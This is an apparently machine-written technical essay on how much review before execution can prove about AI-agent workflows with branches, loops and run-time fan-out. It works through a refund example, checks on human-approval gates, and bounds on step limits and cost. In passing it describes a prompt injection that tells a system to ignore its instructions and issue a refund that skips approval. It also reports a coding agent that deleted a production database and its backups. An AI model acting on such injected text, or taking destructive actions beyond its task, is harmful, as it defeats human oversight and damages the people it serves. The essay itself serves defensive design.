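# Task graphs with loops, branches and run-time fan-out, and what review before execution can bound

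## Background: what a fixed task graph tells a reviewer, and four ways a run can change it

A task graph describes a job as a set of steps and the order between them. Each step is a *node*. An *edge* is an arrow from one node to another, and the step at its head waits for the step at its tail. When no path along the arrows leads back to a node it has already passed, the graph is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. Build tools, data schedulers and scientific workflow systems have long relied on such graphs, and several frameworks for AI agents, LangGraph among them, now have developers lay out an agent's work in a similar form. (An agent, here, is a language model that picks actions and carries them out through tools such as a database or a payment service.)

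The graph exists before the run starts, so a person or a checking program can review it and object before any task executes. This appeals to anyone responsible for the result. How useful the review is depends on how much the run can still change the graph, which varies widely between systems.

### A refund in five steps

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, since it calls for judgement and is full of exceptions. A plain refund workflow has five steps:

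read the request → draft the refund → get human approval → pay → close

The reading step loads the customer's message and the order. A language model then drafts the refund, with an amount and a reason. A person approves or refuses the draft, and a refusal stops the run. If the draft is approved, the payment step sends the money and the closing step marks the case as settled.

A reviewer can list every step that might run and knows the order in which they would run. A directed graph has a linear order that follows all its arrows exactly when it has no cycle, and this graph has only one such order, so payment cannot come before approval. If drafting and a credit check ran side by side, two orders would be possible, and the reviewer would have to be content with either. Each step runs at most once, because no path returns to it. If every step finishes, the run ends, because there is nothing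 left to start after the fifth step.

The claims about ending and repetition need some care. The approval step may never end, because the approver may never respond. For this reason, *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a human checkpoint as a point where a run can stop. If every step has a time limit, the reviewer can calculate an upper bound on the duration of the whole run by multiplying each step's time limit by the number of attempts allowed, adding up the results, and then adding any pauses between attempts.

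A step may also run more than once. An engine, the program that runs a task graph, can often retry a failed step, but the number of retries is in the settings, so a reviewer who reads only the arrows will miss it. In Step Functions, Amazon's workflow service, a task in a "Standard" workflow never runs more than once unless the developer has specified retries, according to AWS's *Choosing workflow type in Step Functions*, which recommends this type for payments. With an asynchronous "Express" workflow, meant for high volumes, the whole workflow may run more than once.

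Suppose a request to the payment service times out, leaving it unclear whether the money was sent. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on such faults in a simulated set of services, over 25,930 episodes. When the model could look up whether the first request had gone through, the strongest models acted twice in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing, tried again and produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Li proves that checking more carefully does not help unless someone knows how long a request can stay in transit. Until the late request arrives, the model observes exactly what it would if the request had been lost, in which case it would have to resend the request to finish the job.

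The payment service can prevent a retry from repeating a payment. Stripe, a payments company, lets the client attach a label called an *idempotency key* to a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the service saves the result of the first request under that key and returns it for every repeat, without performing the operation again. When every write in Li's simulation accepted such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. So "at most once, retries aside" is a fair reading of the payment step, but a reviewer who cares about the money also has to check the retry setting and the key.

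### What stays open inside a step

A task graph specifies which steps run and when, but not what happens inside them or with which arguments. A refund of 20 dollars to the customer therefore has the same graph as a refund of 20,000 dollars to a stranger. Apache Airflow's *Dags* documents a scheduler whose graph likewise covers order, retries and time limits, but not the contents of a task.

In an agent workflow, a single node such as the drafting node may hold a whole agent. An agent typically runs in a loop, which OpenAI describes as the model calling tools until it meets an exit condition, such as a final answer or a maximum number of turns. The graph shows one node that runs once, but the model may make forty tool calls inside it. If the payment service is among its tools, the agent can make a payment without going through the approval step. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case.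 An agent in the code editor Cursor, trying to resolve a configuration error, wiped a company's production database and every backup in seconds. Its credential allowed far more than the task needed, and the workflow had no human confirmation step.

In their study of bug reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks, they found 783 reports of faults in the wired logic of a workflow. Roughly a quarter of these faults were visible in the arrows alone, such as a route to a step that does not exist. The rest depended on how steps behave, such as a confirmation that fires at the wrong moment. A reviewer can still catch many of these before the run, but needs notes on what each step reads, writes and may do, as well as the drawing.

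### Four changes to the refund workflow

Suppose the company decides that refunds under 50 dollars need no approval. After the drafting step, the developer adds a *conditional edge*, a connection for which a function or a model output determines the destination during the run. Small refunds go straight to payment and large ones go to the approver. This design is sensible and fits OpenAI's advice to have people oversee the authorization of large refunds. The reviewer still has the full list of steps and knows that each runs at most once, but can no longer be certain that a person sees every payment. A careful reviewer assumes that either destination is possible and works with an *over-approximation*, a description that includes every run that can happen and perhaps some that cannot.

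If the branch tests the amount in the draft, the output of a language model determines whether a person reviews the refund, because the model wrote that amount after reading a customer's message. OpenAI's guide gives an example of hostile input in which a message tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. Under the new rule, a 49-dollar refund obtained the same way would reach the payment step without anyone having read the message.

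Orders often contain several items, so the developer might next add an arrow from the payment step back to itself, to be followed as long as items remain. The graph now has a *cycle*, or loop, which is a path that returns to a step already run. With this arrow, one approval precedes all the payments, and the approver may have seen only the first item. If the arrow returns to the drafting step instead, each item gets its own draft and its own approval. An approval precedes every payment in both designs, so a reviewer who checks only that property will pass both. If the small-refund branch is added to the second design, thirty items at 40 dollars each can be refunded without a signature, for a total of 1,200 dollars.

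A loop also means that a reviewer can't assume the run will end. Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow in which a verifying step always handed control back to an analysing step, with no way out of the loop. A runaway loop of this kind cost 47,000 dollars in a single run that should have cost less than 50. LangGraph compiled the faulty graph without an error, though a reviewer can see the missing exit in the graph. A loop that exits only when a model declares the job done shows no such defect, but it may run just as long. The usual safeguard is a *step limit*, a preset number of steps after which the engine stops the run or the loop.

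Instead of looping, the engine can make one copy of the payment step per item and run the copies in parallel. This is *fan-out*, and here it is *run-time fan-out* because the number of items is known only once the order has loaded. The template shows one payment node, but the run may contain three or three hundred. The total paid may be the same as with a loop, but a loop can check before each round how much it has already paid and stop at 500 dollars, while copies that start together may all read a total of zero and so miss the limit. Copies can also overwrite one another's records. Chen and colleagues found this fault in real workflows, where parallel workers wrote to one shared field and only one result survived. If the payment service goes down halfway, some items will have been refunded and others not, in no particular order.

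A run can also change the steps themselves. For example, if a customer asks for store credit and the workflow has no step for it, a model might add one during the run and connect it directly to the draft. The reviewer's list of steps is then incomplete, and the new step lies on a path without approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for checking agent workflow graphs, counts such changes as a distinct threat because guarantees established at deployment may no longer hold unless someone verifies the altered graph again. The alternative is to forbid alterations. Limits outside the graph, such as which accounts the run's credentials can reach, still apply.

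Changes of this kind are older than language-model agents. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that researchers were studying how to steer and modify scientific workflows during a run before AI became common in them, and that a workflow does not have to be a DAG. Using a learned model's output to steer the run is newer. Alnasir grades how far this goes. At the lowest level, a model computes a result within a predetermined workflow. At higher levels, it picks among bounded alternatives, as in the refund branch, or creates, cancels and reprioritises tasks during the run. At the highest level, the workflow's results retrain the model that steers it.

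### Template, realized graph and trace

After such changes, "we reviewed the graph" can mean several things. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for designing agent workflows, distinguishes three objects that are easy to confuse.

The *template* is the reusable specification that exists before any input arrives. The survey defines it as a tuple of nodes (V), edges (E), the settings of each node, namely its prompt, model and tools (Φ), a scheduling or routing policy (Σ), and the set of changes that a run may make (A). The template can be a graph or a program. OpenAI's guide describes frameworks in which developers define every branch and loop upfront as a graph, whereas in OpenAI's own toolkit they write the logic as ordinary code, which the reviewer then reads.

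The *realized graph* is the structure one run actually uses, after choosing its branches and making its copies. The *trace* is the step-by-step record of that run: the state of the system, the action taken, the result and the cost.

Suppose a 30-dollar refund goes through the version with the branch. The template has five steps, but the realized graph has four because this run skipped approval. The trace shows that the model drafted 30 dollars, that the first payment request timed out and that the second went through. This is still too little for a later audit, because a record that payment followed drafting does not explain why approval was skipped. Alnasir would also record the model version, its input and the threshold or rule that sent the run down this path.

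Scientific computing has older terms for the two ends of this scheme. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) describes the plan as *prospective provenance* and what happened as *retrospective provenance*. The realized graph sits between them. It matters most for review because systems differ in whether it exists early enough for anyone to read.

### When the structure becomes final, and how much may change

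Yue and colleagues classify systems by two properties. One is when the structure becomes final: *offline* (before deployment), *pre-execution* (for each run, before it starts) or *in-execution* (while it runs). The other is how much of the structure a run may change: *none*, *select*, *generate* or *edit*. Applied to refunds, the classes look like this:

| What a run may change | Typical timing | Refund example | What a reviewer can read before the first step |
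|---|---|---|---|
| None | Offline | The five steps, with any branches and loops the developer wrote in | The template, once for all runs |
| Select | Pre-execution | A larger graph of twelve steps, from which a router drops those this request does not need | The larger graph, and the selection if it is already made |
| Generate | Pre-execution | A model writes a new plan for each request | The plan, afresh for every run |
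| Edit | In-execution | A model adds a store-credit step halfway | The starting graph and any rules on editing it |

The survey places branches and loops that a developer wrote in advance under "none". Its example is "if retrieval fails, retry once", which counts as static because the template already contains the rule. By the same reasoning, the payment step copied per item is static, since the data determines only the number of copies. The branch, the loop and the fan-out therefore fall in the same class as the plain five-step line, and only the added store-credit step falls outside it. This grouping is reasonable for comparing design methods, which is the survey's purpose, but it is too coarse for a reviewer, who can read all the rules in a static graph and may still be unable to tell how many payments will follow from them.

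The distinction between "none" and "select" matters less for review than for the survey. A router that drops steps from a larger graph and a branch that skips approval raise the same problem, and a reviewer can deal with both by assuming that every permitted path can happen. Yue and colleagues point out in favour of selection that the selected graph inherits its validity from the larger one. However, selection can never add a check that the larger graph lacks.

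Moving from selection to generation is the bigger step because it changes what has to be reviewed. A company's lawyers and engineers can spend a week on one template, but they can't do that for a plan that a model writes for each of ten thousand requests, so a program must do most of the checking. A program can check a plan that is complete before the run, and Yue and colleagues consider such a plan easier to validate than a graph that changes during execution. Editing the graph during the run requires more validation, as well as stopping rules and budget limits. The survey lists the tension between making workflows expressive and keeping them verifiable among the field's open problems. Whether the added freedom produces better results is a separate empirical question.

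### Five questions for a review

A reviewer needs finer questions than whether a workflow is static. Five of them separate the versions of the refund workflow:

1. **Which steps can run?** The answer is a complete list, or at least a list of the tools and permissions from which a run can build new steps.
2. **In what order?** For refunds the pressing case is the *gate*, a step such as approval that must come before a sensitive one. The reviewer has to ask whether any path goes round it, and also whether one passage through it covers one payment or many.
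3. **How often?** A useful answer is a number for each sensitive step, with retries, loop rounds and parallel copies all counted.
4. **On what inputs?** This covers the amount and the account in the payment step, and whether text from a stranger can influence either.
5. **Does the run end?** This differs from asking how often a step runs. A loop that pays each item on an order once will end, provided each payment does, because every order has finitely many items. Nobody can say beforehand whether that means three payments or three hundred.

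## What can be proved about a graph with branches and loops

A reviewer can prove quite a lot about which steps can run and in what order, even when a graph has branches and loops. These proofs take little work because they ignore the conditions on the arrows. It is harder to prove how often a step runs or whether the run ends. That requires numbers that the arrows do not contain, and the known proofs rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

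### Treating every arrow as possible

A reviewer who uses only the arrows over-approximates what the graph can do, for instance by allowing both destinations of the small-refund branch for any amount. If the drawing has every arrow the engine can follow, the reviewer can therefore trust that a step no path leads to will never run, whatever the customer writes or the model answers.

A check that ignores the conditions on branches can raise false alarms. Suppose the company sends refunds over 500 dollars by bank transfer and all others to the customer's card. Because refunds under 50 dollars skip the approver, the graph now has a path from the draft to a bank transfer with no approval on it. The check will report this path, although no run can take it, since no amount is both under 50 and over 500. The reviewer can dismiss the alarm after reading both conditions, provided both test the same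 stored amount. If the transfer condition instead uses an amount that a model reads again from the customer's message, the two amounts may differ, and a run could then take the path.

*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on reasoning about programs without running them, calls an approximation conservative when all its errors are in the same direction. The safe direction depends on what the analysis is used for. People call a verification tool *sound* if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, even if it gives false warnings, but they call an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses some. Buyers of a "sound" checker for agent workflows should ask which meaning the seller intends.

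Xavier and colleagues prove that their graph checks are sound in the verification sense, meaning that the checks miss no violation the graph allows. They accept false alarms from paths that a router's conditions rule out, but did not measure how common these alarms are. This gap matters because, as Møller and Schwartzbach point out, nobody will use a bug finder that reports many false positives.

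An over-approximation cannot show that something *can* happen. Suppose the payment loop exits when the balance is exactly zero, and rounding leaves one cent. A check for a reachable exit passes because the arrow to the closing step exists, but no run follows that arrow. The check is informative only when it fails, because if the graph has no path to the closing step, no run can close the case.

A run may never take an available exit. Xavier and colleagues check that every step the run can reach has some path to an exit, which catches a loop with no way out but not a loop that continues because a model never selects the exit. They also prove that if every step except the exits has an outgoing arrow, every complete trace finishes at an exit. This does not guarantee that runs end, because their definition of a trace covers only finite sequences and so excludes a run that circles forever.

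### Why no tool can read every condition exactly

A better tool might also read the conditions and discard the impossible paths. This is easy for comparisons with 50 and 500, but impossible in general for conditions that contain arbitrary code, and it can be very hard even when the code is short.

Suppose a developer lets a refund skip approval if three integers in the request have cubes that add up to 42. The condition fits on one line and has no loop, but to know whether a refund can skip approval, a reviewer has to know whether three such integers exist. That was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, as Møller and Schwartzbach recount, and settling it took over a million hours of computing. The integers exist, so a refund can skip approval.

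The general obstacle is Rice's theorem of 1953. If a question about the behaviour of programs in an ordinary programming language has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly for every program. Møller and Schwartzbach demonstrate this for one question with a short reduction that also works for refunds. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a workflow can pay without approval. For any program P, one can build a refund workflow in which the branch condition first runs P and, once P has finished, sends the refund straight to payment. This workflow can pay without approval exactly if P finishes. The tool could therefore determine, for any program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

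Møller and Schwartzbach show that the problem stays undecidable even if the tool only has to handle programs that always halt, so requiring every condition to finish does not remove the obstacle. In the refund example, take any program T and write a condition that runs T on its own code for as many steps as the customer's message has characters. If T accepts within that many steps, the refund skips approval. This condition always finishes, but a long enough message lets the refund skip approval exactly when T accepts its own code, and no tool can decide that for every T. A hard cap on message length would leave finitely many cases, which a tool could check in principle, but trying every possible message of a thousand characters is infeasible.

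Fixing the rule first and asking the tool only to check it does not help either. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking a proposed one, and prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both.

A reviewer hardly needs the theorem when a branch depends on a model's output, because nobody can work out from the prompt and the model's weights which label the model will return for every message it might receive. It is safer to assume that the model may return any label. Ignoring the branch conditions in this way replaces an undecidable question with a search through a finite graph, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of steps and arrows.

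### Three checks on the refund workflow

The simplest check is *reachability*. The reviewer, or a program, starts with a set that contains only the reading step, then adds every step that an arrow leads to from a step already in the set, and stops when there is nothing new to add. For the plain refund workflow, the final set is reading, drafting, approval, payment and closing. If the same file also defines a step that writes off a customer's debt, but no arrow leads to it, that step never enters the set, so no run of this graph executes it. The search ends even if the graph has a loop that would keep a run going forever, because an arrow from payment back to payment adds nothing new to the set.

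*Gate coverage* is the same search with the gate removed. Xavier and colleagues delete the human steps together with their arrows and search again from the start. In the plain workflow the search now finds reading and drafting and gets no further. Payment is out of reach, so every path to it must have gone through approval. With the small-refund branch, the search finds payment after all, and it can report the offending path:

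read → draft → pay

In graph theory, a step that lies on every path to another step *dominates* it. Because of the branch, approval no longer dominates payment. The company wanted small refunds to skip approval, so deleting the branch would be a poor fix. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for human approval in language-model workflows, allows a *branch-specific cut*, in which different branches need different gates. A large refund might need a person's approval, while a small one might need to pass a step that adds up what the customer has already received this month. Neither gate dominates payment, but deleting both makes payment unreachable. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a validator for such plans on synthetic examples. It accepted the faultless plans and rejected those with a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, or an uncovered path. All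 the plans were acyclic, so the results don't show how the validator would handle loops.

Even in a graph without loops, gate coverage proves only that the approval step ran before payment, not that the approver agreed. If a developer mistakenly connects the "refused" arrow to payment, the check still passes because every path to payment goes through the approval step. A stricter version keeps the approval step, deletes only its "approved" arrow, and searches for a path to payment. It finds one along the "refused" arrow, which reveals the mistake.

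The check also depends on the graph showing every path a run can take. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if a run can take a path outside the validated plan, the plan looks covered even though the execution is not. The drafting agent that holds a payment tool is an example.

The third check concerns *fresh approval*. In the earlier workflow, every refund needs a signature. If the loop runs from payment to payment, the workflow passes the gate coverage check even though a single approval serves for every item on the order. The search misses this because it records only which steps it has visited, not what happened on the way.

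The missing information fits into a *finite automaton*, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. This one needs three states:

- *None*: no unused approval exists. The automaton starts here.
- *Ready*: a person has approved, and no payment has used the approval yet.
- *Violation*: a payment has happened without an unused approval. The automaton never leaves this state.

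An approval moves the automaton from state "none" to "ready". A payment in "ready" uses up the approval and returns the automaton to "none". A payment in "none" moves it to "violation". Reading, drafting and closing do not change the state.

The search now runs over pairs. Each pair consists of the step that has just run and the state of the automaton after it. For the loop from payment to payment, leaving out the arrow by which a refusal ends the run, the search finds six pairs:

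| Pair | Step just run | State of the automaton | Reached from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | none | start |
| 2 | draft | none | pair 1 |
| 3 | approve | ready | pair 2 |
| 4 | pay | none | pair 3 |
| 5 | close | none | pair 4 |
| 6 | pay | **violation** | pair 4 |

Following the last column back from pair 6 gives the path that breaks the rule:

read → draft → approve → pay → pay

The search continues at the second payment and finds the fault because it has not yet visited the combination of payment and violation. A search over steps alone would have stopped there, since it had already visited the payment step.

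To repair the loop, the developer moves the head of the arrow from the payment step to the drafting step. The search proceeds as before up to the first payment. From there it can go to closing, or to drafting with the automaton in state none, which is pair 2 again. The search has no new pairs to explore and has found no violation. These five pairs cover every run of the loop, however many items the order has. If the developer puts the small-refund branch back, the search immediately finds a violation along the path from reading through drafting to payment.

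Xavier and colleagues call this construction the product of the graph and the automaton. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of steps times the number of states, which is 15 here. The largest search in their tests visited 24 pairs. The idea comes from *model checking*, the exhaustive search of a system's states for violations of a rule. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe model checking as the most common algorithm behind attempts to verify agents' plans.

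The rule needs as much care as the graph. The policy language of Xavier and colleagues has a ready-made pattern for "after *a*, *b* must happen before *a* happens again". With payment for *a* and approval for *b*, the pattern requires fresh approval for every payment except the first, because its automaton has the same three states but starts in ready. An order with one item could therefore go straight from draft to payment and satisfy the rule. A developer who uses the pattern also has to run the gate-coverage check to protect the first payment.

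Such mistakes are likely when a model turns an English sentence into a formal rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, between 24.8% and 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Someone should read the automaton itself, or try it on a few paths that should fail, before relying on a proof that uses it.

If a step can revise the draft between approval and payment, a person might approve 20 dollars and the run might pay 200. The reviewer can catch this ordering by resetting the automaton to none at every revision, so that a payment after a revision counts as a violation. The graph does not contain the amounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle them during the run by giving the credential for the sensitive action to one small component that the agent cannot control. Before acting, this component compares a fingerprint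 of the draft with the one stored in the approval, and it accepts each decision only once per transaction.

The three-state automaton gives wrong results if parallel copies share it. Suppose two items need separate approvals and the events arrive in the order approve A, approve B, pay A, pay B. The first payment sets the automaton to none, so the second triggers a false alarm. If the order is approve A, pay B, the automaton raises no alarm, even though nobody approved item B. Each item needs its own automaton. If the copies share no data and each pays only its own item, the reviewer can check one copy and apply the result to all of them, however many the run creates.

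### What remains open after the checks pass

A workflow can pass all three checks and still have billions of possible runs. Suppose one step holds an agent that in each round uses one of three tools to look up an order, consult the refund policy or message the customer. Over 20 rounds, there are 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, possible sequences of tools. Testing one per second would take about 110 years. If the agent may also stop after any earlier round, the total rises to 5,230,176,600. These figures cover only the choice of tool, not the text of the messages or any other argument.

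The search over pairs can handle such numbers because it merges all histories that end in the same pair. This also means it can't prove anything that depends on information the pairs leave out. To prove that one order never leads to more than 500 dollars in refunds, the reviewer would have to add the running total to the automaton. In whole dollars that takes 501 values plus a violation state, which is still a small search. But a model writes each amount, so the search has to allow any amount in any round, and it will find a violation immediately unless a step before payment compares the new total with the limit. The reviewer then has to include that step's condition in the search instead of treating both of its exits as possible. This is feasible because the comparison is arithmetic on a stored number. If a model judges whether the total seems reasonable instead, this proof isn't possible.

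Nested limits on repetition multiply. A 20-round loop inside each of 100 parallel copies allows 2,000 rounds. If each round can make one payment and the engine may attempt each step three times, there can be up to 6,000 payment attempts. Running the copies in parallel saves time but doesn't change the count. When the number of copies depends on the data, the reviewer can only express the limit on rounds as 20 times the number of items. Capping the number of items per order turns that formula into a fixed number.

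### Bounded loops in a formal calculus

In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) works out formally what a step limit on a loop guarantees. λ_A is a small language for describing agents. It adds model calls, tool calls, memory and a bounded loop, written fixₙ, to the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program consists of functions applied to inputs.

The loop repeats by calling itself. Its body is a function that receives the current input together with a handle, and calling the handle starts the loop again with a smaller budget. Two rules define this:

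- fix₀ returns its input unchanged.
- For n above zero, fixₙ runs the body once and gives it a handle to fixₙ₋₁.

Each run of the body is an *unfolding*. An agent with a limit of 20 rounds corresponds to fix₂₀. In each round, a model picks a tool, the tool runs, and the body calls the handle with the result added to the input. If the model picks the "terminate" tool, the body returns without calling the handle, which ends the loop.

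Liu states two theorems that are useful to a reviewer because neither depends on the model ending the loop. The termination theorem states that, for every n, body and input, fixₙ ends after at most n unfoldings, provided that each model or tool call ends. The cost theorem states that the total cost is at most n times the cost of the most expensive single call. A preset n would then be an *effective bound*, a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on model output.

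A limit on rounds can't guarantee that a run ends if one of its calls never does, as when an approver doesn't respond. Liu acknowledges that the formal development treats model and tool calls as functions that always return a result, while real services have timeouts and rate limits. A reviewer therefore still needs time limits on individual steps.

Under the rule for fix₀, a loop that runs out of budget returns whatever it has at that point, in the same form as a finished answer. If a payment step follows a drafting loop, the draft alone doesn't show whether the model marked it complete or the loop ran out of rounds. Liu calls running out of rounds forced truncation and has a checking tool warn about it. In a refund workflow, the safe design has a separate arrow from an exhausted loop to a person.

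#### The price of a round

The proof of the cost theorem wrongly assumes that each unfolding makes at most one call. The same sentence of the proof has the body call the model and then select a tool, and Liu's rule for the standard agent loop contains both a model call and a tool call in every round. If a model call costs $0.01 and a tool call costs $0.05, the theorem gives a maximum of 20 × $0.05 = $1.00 for 20 rounds, but a run that uses the tool in every round costs 20 × ($0.01 + $0.05) = $1.20.

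Liu's figures reflect both readings. After the theorem, Liu gives a maximum of $0.20 for an agent with 20 rounds and model calls at $0.01 each. In the evaluation, Liu allows two calls per round for agents that use tools and gives a maximum of $0.40. The agents in that evaluation stopped early, so the discrepancy could not show up in their runs. For example, a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds made 15 calls, which is within both the 20-call and 40-call limits.

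Multiplying n by the highest cost of a whole round fixes this. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025), a formal system that attaches cost limits to the types of programs, gives rules for calculating that cost. The costs of consecutive parts are added together, and a choice between branches costs as much as its most expensive branch. If the agent can choose between a tool at $0.05 and another at $0.02, a round costs at most $0.01 + $0.05. The core of the system has no recursion, and the paper proves the limits for recursive functions separately. In general, the cost of a fixed piece of workflow follows from its parts by simple rules, but the number of repetitions needs a separate argument.

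The figure of $0.06 per round assumes that every model call costs the same. In Liu's agent loop, each round appends the latest tool result to the input of the next, and providers commonly charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose the input starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per round. Over 20 rounds, the input totals 420,000 tokens. Multiplying the first round's input by 20 gives 40,000, less than a tenth of that total. The bound holds again if the reviewer prices every call at the longest input and output the settings allow, though it is then loose.

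#### A body that calls itself twice

The termination theorem has a similar gap. Its proof says that the body can call the handle at most once per unfolding, which leads to a total of 1 + (n − 1) = n. Nothing in the theorem's statement requires this. Consider a body that improves a draft, calls the handle on the result, and then calls the handle again on what comes back. With a budget of 1 there is one unfolding. With a budget of 2, the first unfolding starts two more, for a total of three. With a budget of 3 there are seven. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then

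U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2 × U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

For n = 20, this gives 1,048,575 unfoldings, but the theorem's bound is 20. At $0.06 each, the maximum cost is $62,914.50, compared with $1.20 under the corrected cost bound.

The bounded loop still terminates, because every call has a smaller budget than the one that made it. But n limits only how deeply the calls nest, so the count that a reviewer would use for budgeting no longer holds.

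Liu's type system allows this body. It requires the body to turn one function of type τ → τ, for some type τ, into another. The handle has type τ → τ, so applying it to an input of type τ gives a result of type τ, and the body can apply the handle again to that result. To exclude this case, a type system would have to track how often the body uses the handle. An *affine* type system lets a program use such a value at most once, and with that restriction Liu's counting argument holds.

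Liu verified much of the theory in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The listed results include the termination of bounded loops but not the cost bound. Coq can't have confirmed a limit of n unfoldings for all bodies, since the body with two calls is a counterexample. The verified theorem must either be weaker, for instance showing only that the loop ends, or rest on an extra assumption, such as a single call to the handle. Readers can check which once Liu releases the Coq code, as promised, upon publication.

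The flaw does no harm in an ordinary agent loop. When Liu translates a loop of model and tool calls into λ_A, each branch either runs a tool and calls the handle once, or stops, so a maximum depth of 20 does mean at most 20 rounds. The flaw matters when an agent can launch further copies of itself. A reviewer who finds "maximum depth 20" in the settings of such a system knows that it will eventually stop, but very little about how much it will cost to run.

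A program that calls itself several times is manageable if each call gets a smaller share of the work. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) describes a method for long texts in which a program splits the text and calls itself on the parts. The proof that the program ends assigns every input a rank and shows that each recursive call strictly lowers it. A recurrence over the parts gives the amount of computation. If the program halves a text of 100,000 tokens until each piece has at most 10,000, it needs four levels of splitting and produces 16 pieces. A text twice as long produces 32. The number of pieces is proportional to the length of the text, even though every call above the lowest level starts two more.

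The loop that pays for the items on an order ends for the same reason, since the list of unpaid items gets shorter every round. It needs no step limit as long as no step in the loop can add to the list. If the drafting model may add items it finds in the customer's message, the list can grow as fast as the run pays for items, and only a preset limit will stop the loop.

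## What build-system theory says about dependencies known before and during a run

The checks for reachability and gate coverage search a complete graph. If the result of one step determines which step comes next, part of that graph is missing until the first step has run. Developers of *build systems*, which run compilers and other tools in the right order to turn source code into finished software, have long dealt with this problem, and their theory describes exactly how much a reviewer can know before a run.

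*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) describes Make, Excel and several other systems with one small set of definitions. Each task computes one value and gets the values it depends on by calling a function named `fetch`. If a requested value is missing or out of date, the build system first runs the task that produces it. A task therefore specifies what it needs, unlike a step in the refund workflow, whose arrows lead to the steps that follow it. In Excel, each formula is a task, and the cells it reads are its dependencies.

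### One task in three forms

Suppose the refund workflow has a task called `clearance`, which decides whether a payment may go ahead. In the simplest version, it always needs the draft and a person's approval:

```
clearance = check(fetch("draft"), fetch("approval"))
```

This task is *applicative* because both dependencies are written in the code and no result can change them. The names of the classes come from functional programming, but the distinction can be understood without the mathematics behind them.

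Another version adds the small-refund branch. Small amounts need only a look at what the customer has already received this month:

```
clearance = choose(is_small(fetch("draft")),
                   fetch("monthly_total"),
                   fetch("approval"))
```

This task is *selective*. *Selective Applicative Functors* (Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this class for programs that declare every step in advance but choose at run time which steps to execute. `choose` receives both alternatives before either has started, so a program can list them without knowing the amount.

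In the last version, the draft has a field that contains the name of the check:

```
draft = fetch("draft")
clearance = fetch(draft.check)
```

This task is *monadic*, meaning it computes a dependency from an earlier result. The Excel formula `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` does the same. It joins the letter A to the number in C1 and reads the cell with that name, so nobody can tell which cell it needs until C1 has a value. If a model writes the refund draft, its output also determines which check that draft has to pass.

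A reviewer can extract the following from each version:

| Form | Steps that may run | Steps that must run |
|---|---|---|
| Applicative | draft, approval | draft, approval |
| Selective | draft, monthly total, approval | draft |
| Monadic | draft, and any other step in the system | draft |

The *may-run set* is an over-approximation of the steps a run executes. The *must-run set* is an *under-approximation*, so every run that completes the task executes every step in it and perhaps others. For the applicative task, the two sets are the same, so the reviewer knows exactly which steps a completed run executes. For the selective task, a reviewer who wants a signature on every refund can see that approval may run but doesn't have to. For the monadic task, the may-run set is correct but gives the reviewer little information unless the developer restricts which steps exist.

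A model can make the choice in either a selective or a monadic workflow. The difference is whether its possible answers can be listed. In a talk on the selective class, Mokhov and colleagues point out that a true-or-false condition has only two outcomes, so a program can follow both, and they extend this to any type with finitely many values. A model that must answer with one of three labels therefore keeps the workflow selective, provided the code has a destination for each label. If the model writes the name of the next step as free text, the workflow becomes monadic.

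### Listing the steps without running them

A person can read the dependencies off a three-line task, but a large workflow needs a program to find them. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov et al.) does this by running the task with a substitute for `fetch` that adds each requested name to a list instead of returning a value. For a cell with the formula A1 + A2, the program produces the list A1, A2 without reading the numbers or adding them. This works because an applicative task never uses a value to decide what to request.

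*Free Applicative Functors* (Capriotti and Kaposi, 2014) had already shown how to build small programming languages that allow such analysis because the structure of each program is fixed beforehand. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) uses the technique in a numerical physics project, where a single function both describes how to build an element and determines its dependencies. If separate functions did this, someone would have to update the list of dependencies by hand whenever the computation changed, as with a workflow diagram drawn by hand.

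For a selective task, the substitute needs a rule for `choose`. A rule that records both alternatives produces the may-run set, while one that ignores both produces the must-run set. Debian's *Build.hs*, an example file from the library for selective programs, includes a task equivalent to `IF(C1=1,B2,A2)`. Its may-run set is C1, B2 and A2, and its must-run set is C1 alone.

Suppose that formula is in B1, and B2 contains `IF(C1=1,A1,B1)`. According to the may-run sets, B1 and B2 depend on each other, so a tool like Make could not put them in order. Like the impossible path to a bank transfer, this cycle can't occur in any run, because both formulas test the same cell. If C1 is 1, B1 reads B2 and B2 reads A1. Otherwise, B2 reads B1 and B1 reads A2.

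The must-run set can also omit steps that every run performs. Another task in the example file reads A1 and A2, then uses the results to choose which of C5, C6, D5 and D6 to read. Every run reads both A1 and A2, but the must-run set contains only A1. The method ignores the request for A2 because it comes after the first choice, even though both alternatives contain it. Similarly, if both branches of a refund workflow led to the same fraud check, the must-run set would omit the check. The search with the gate removed is a more precise way to find out whether a run can avoid a step.

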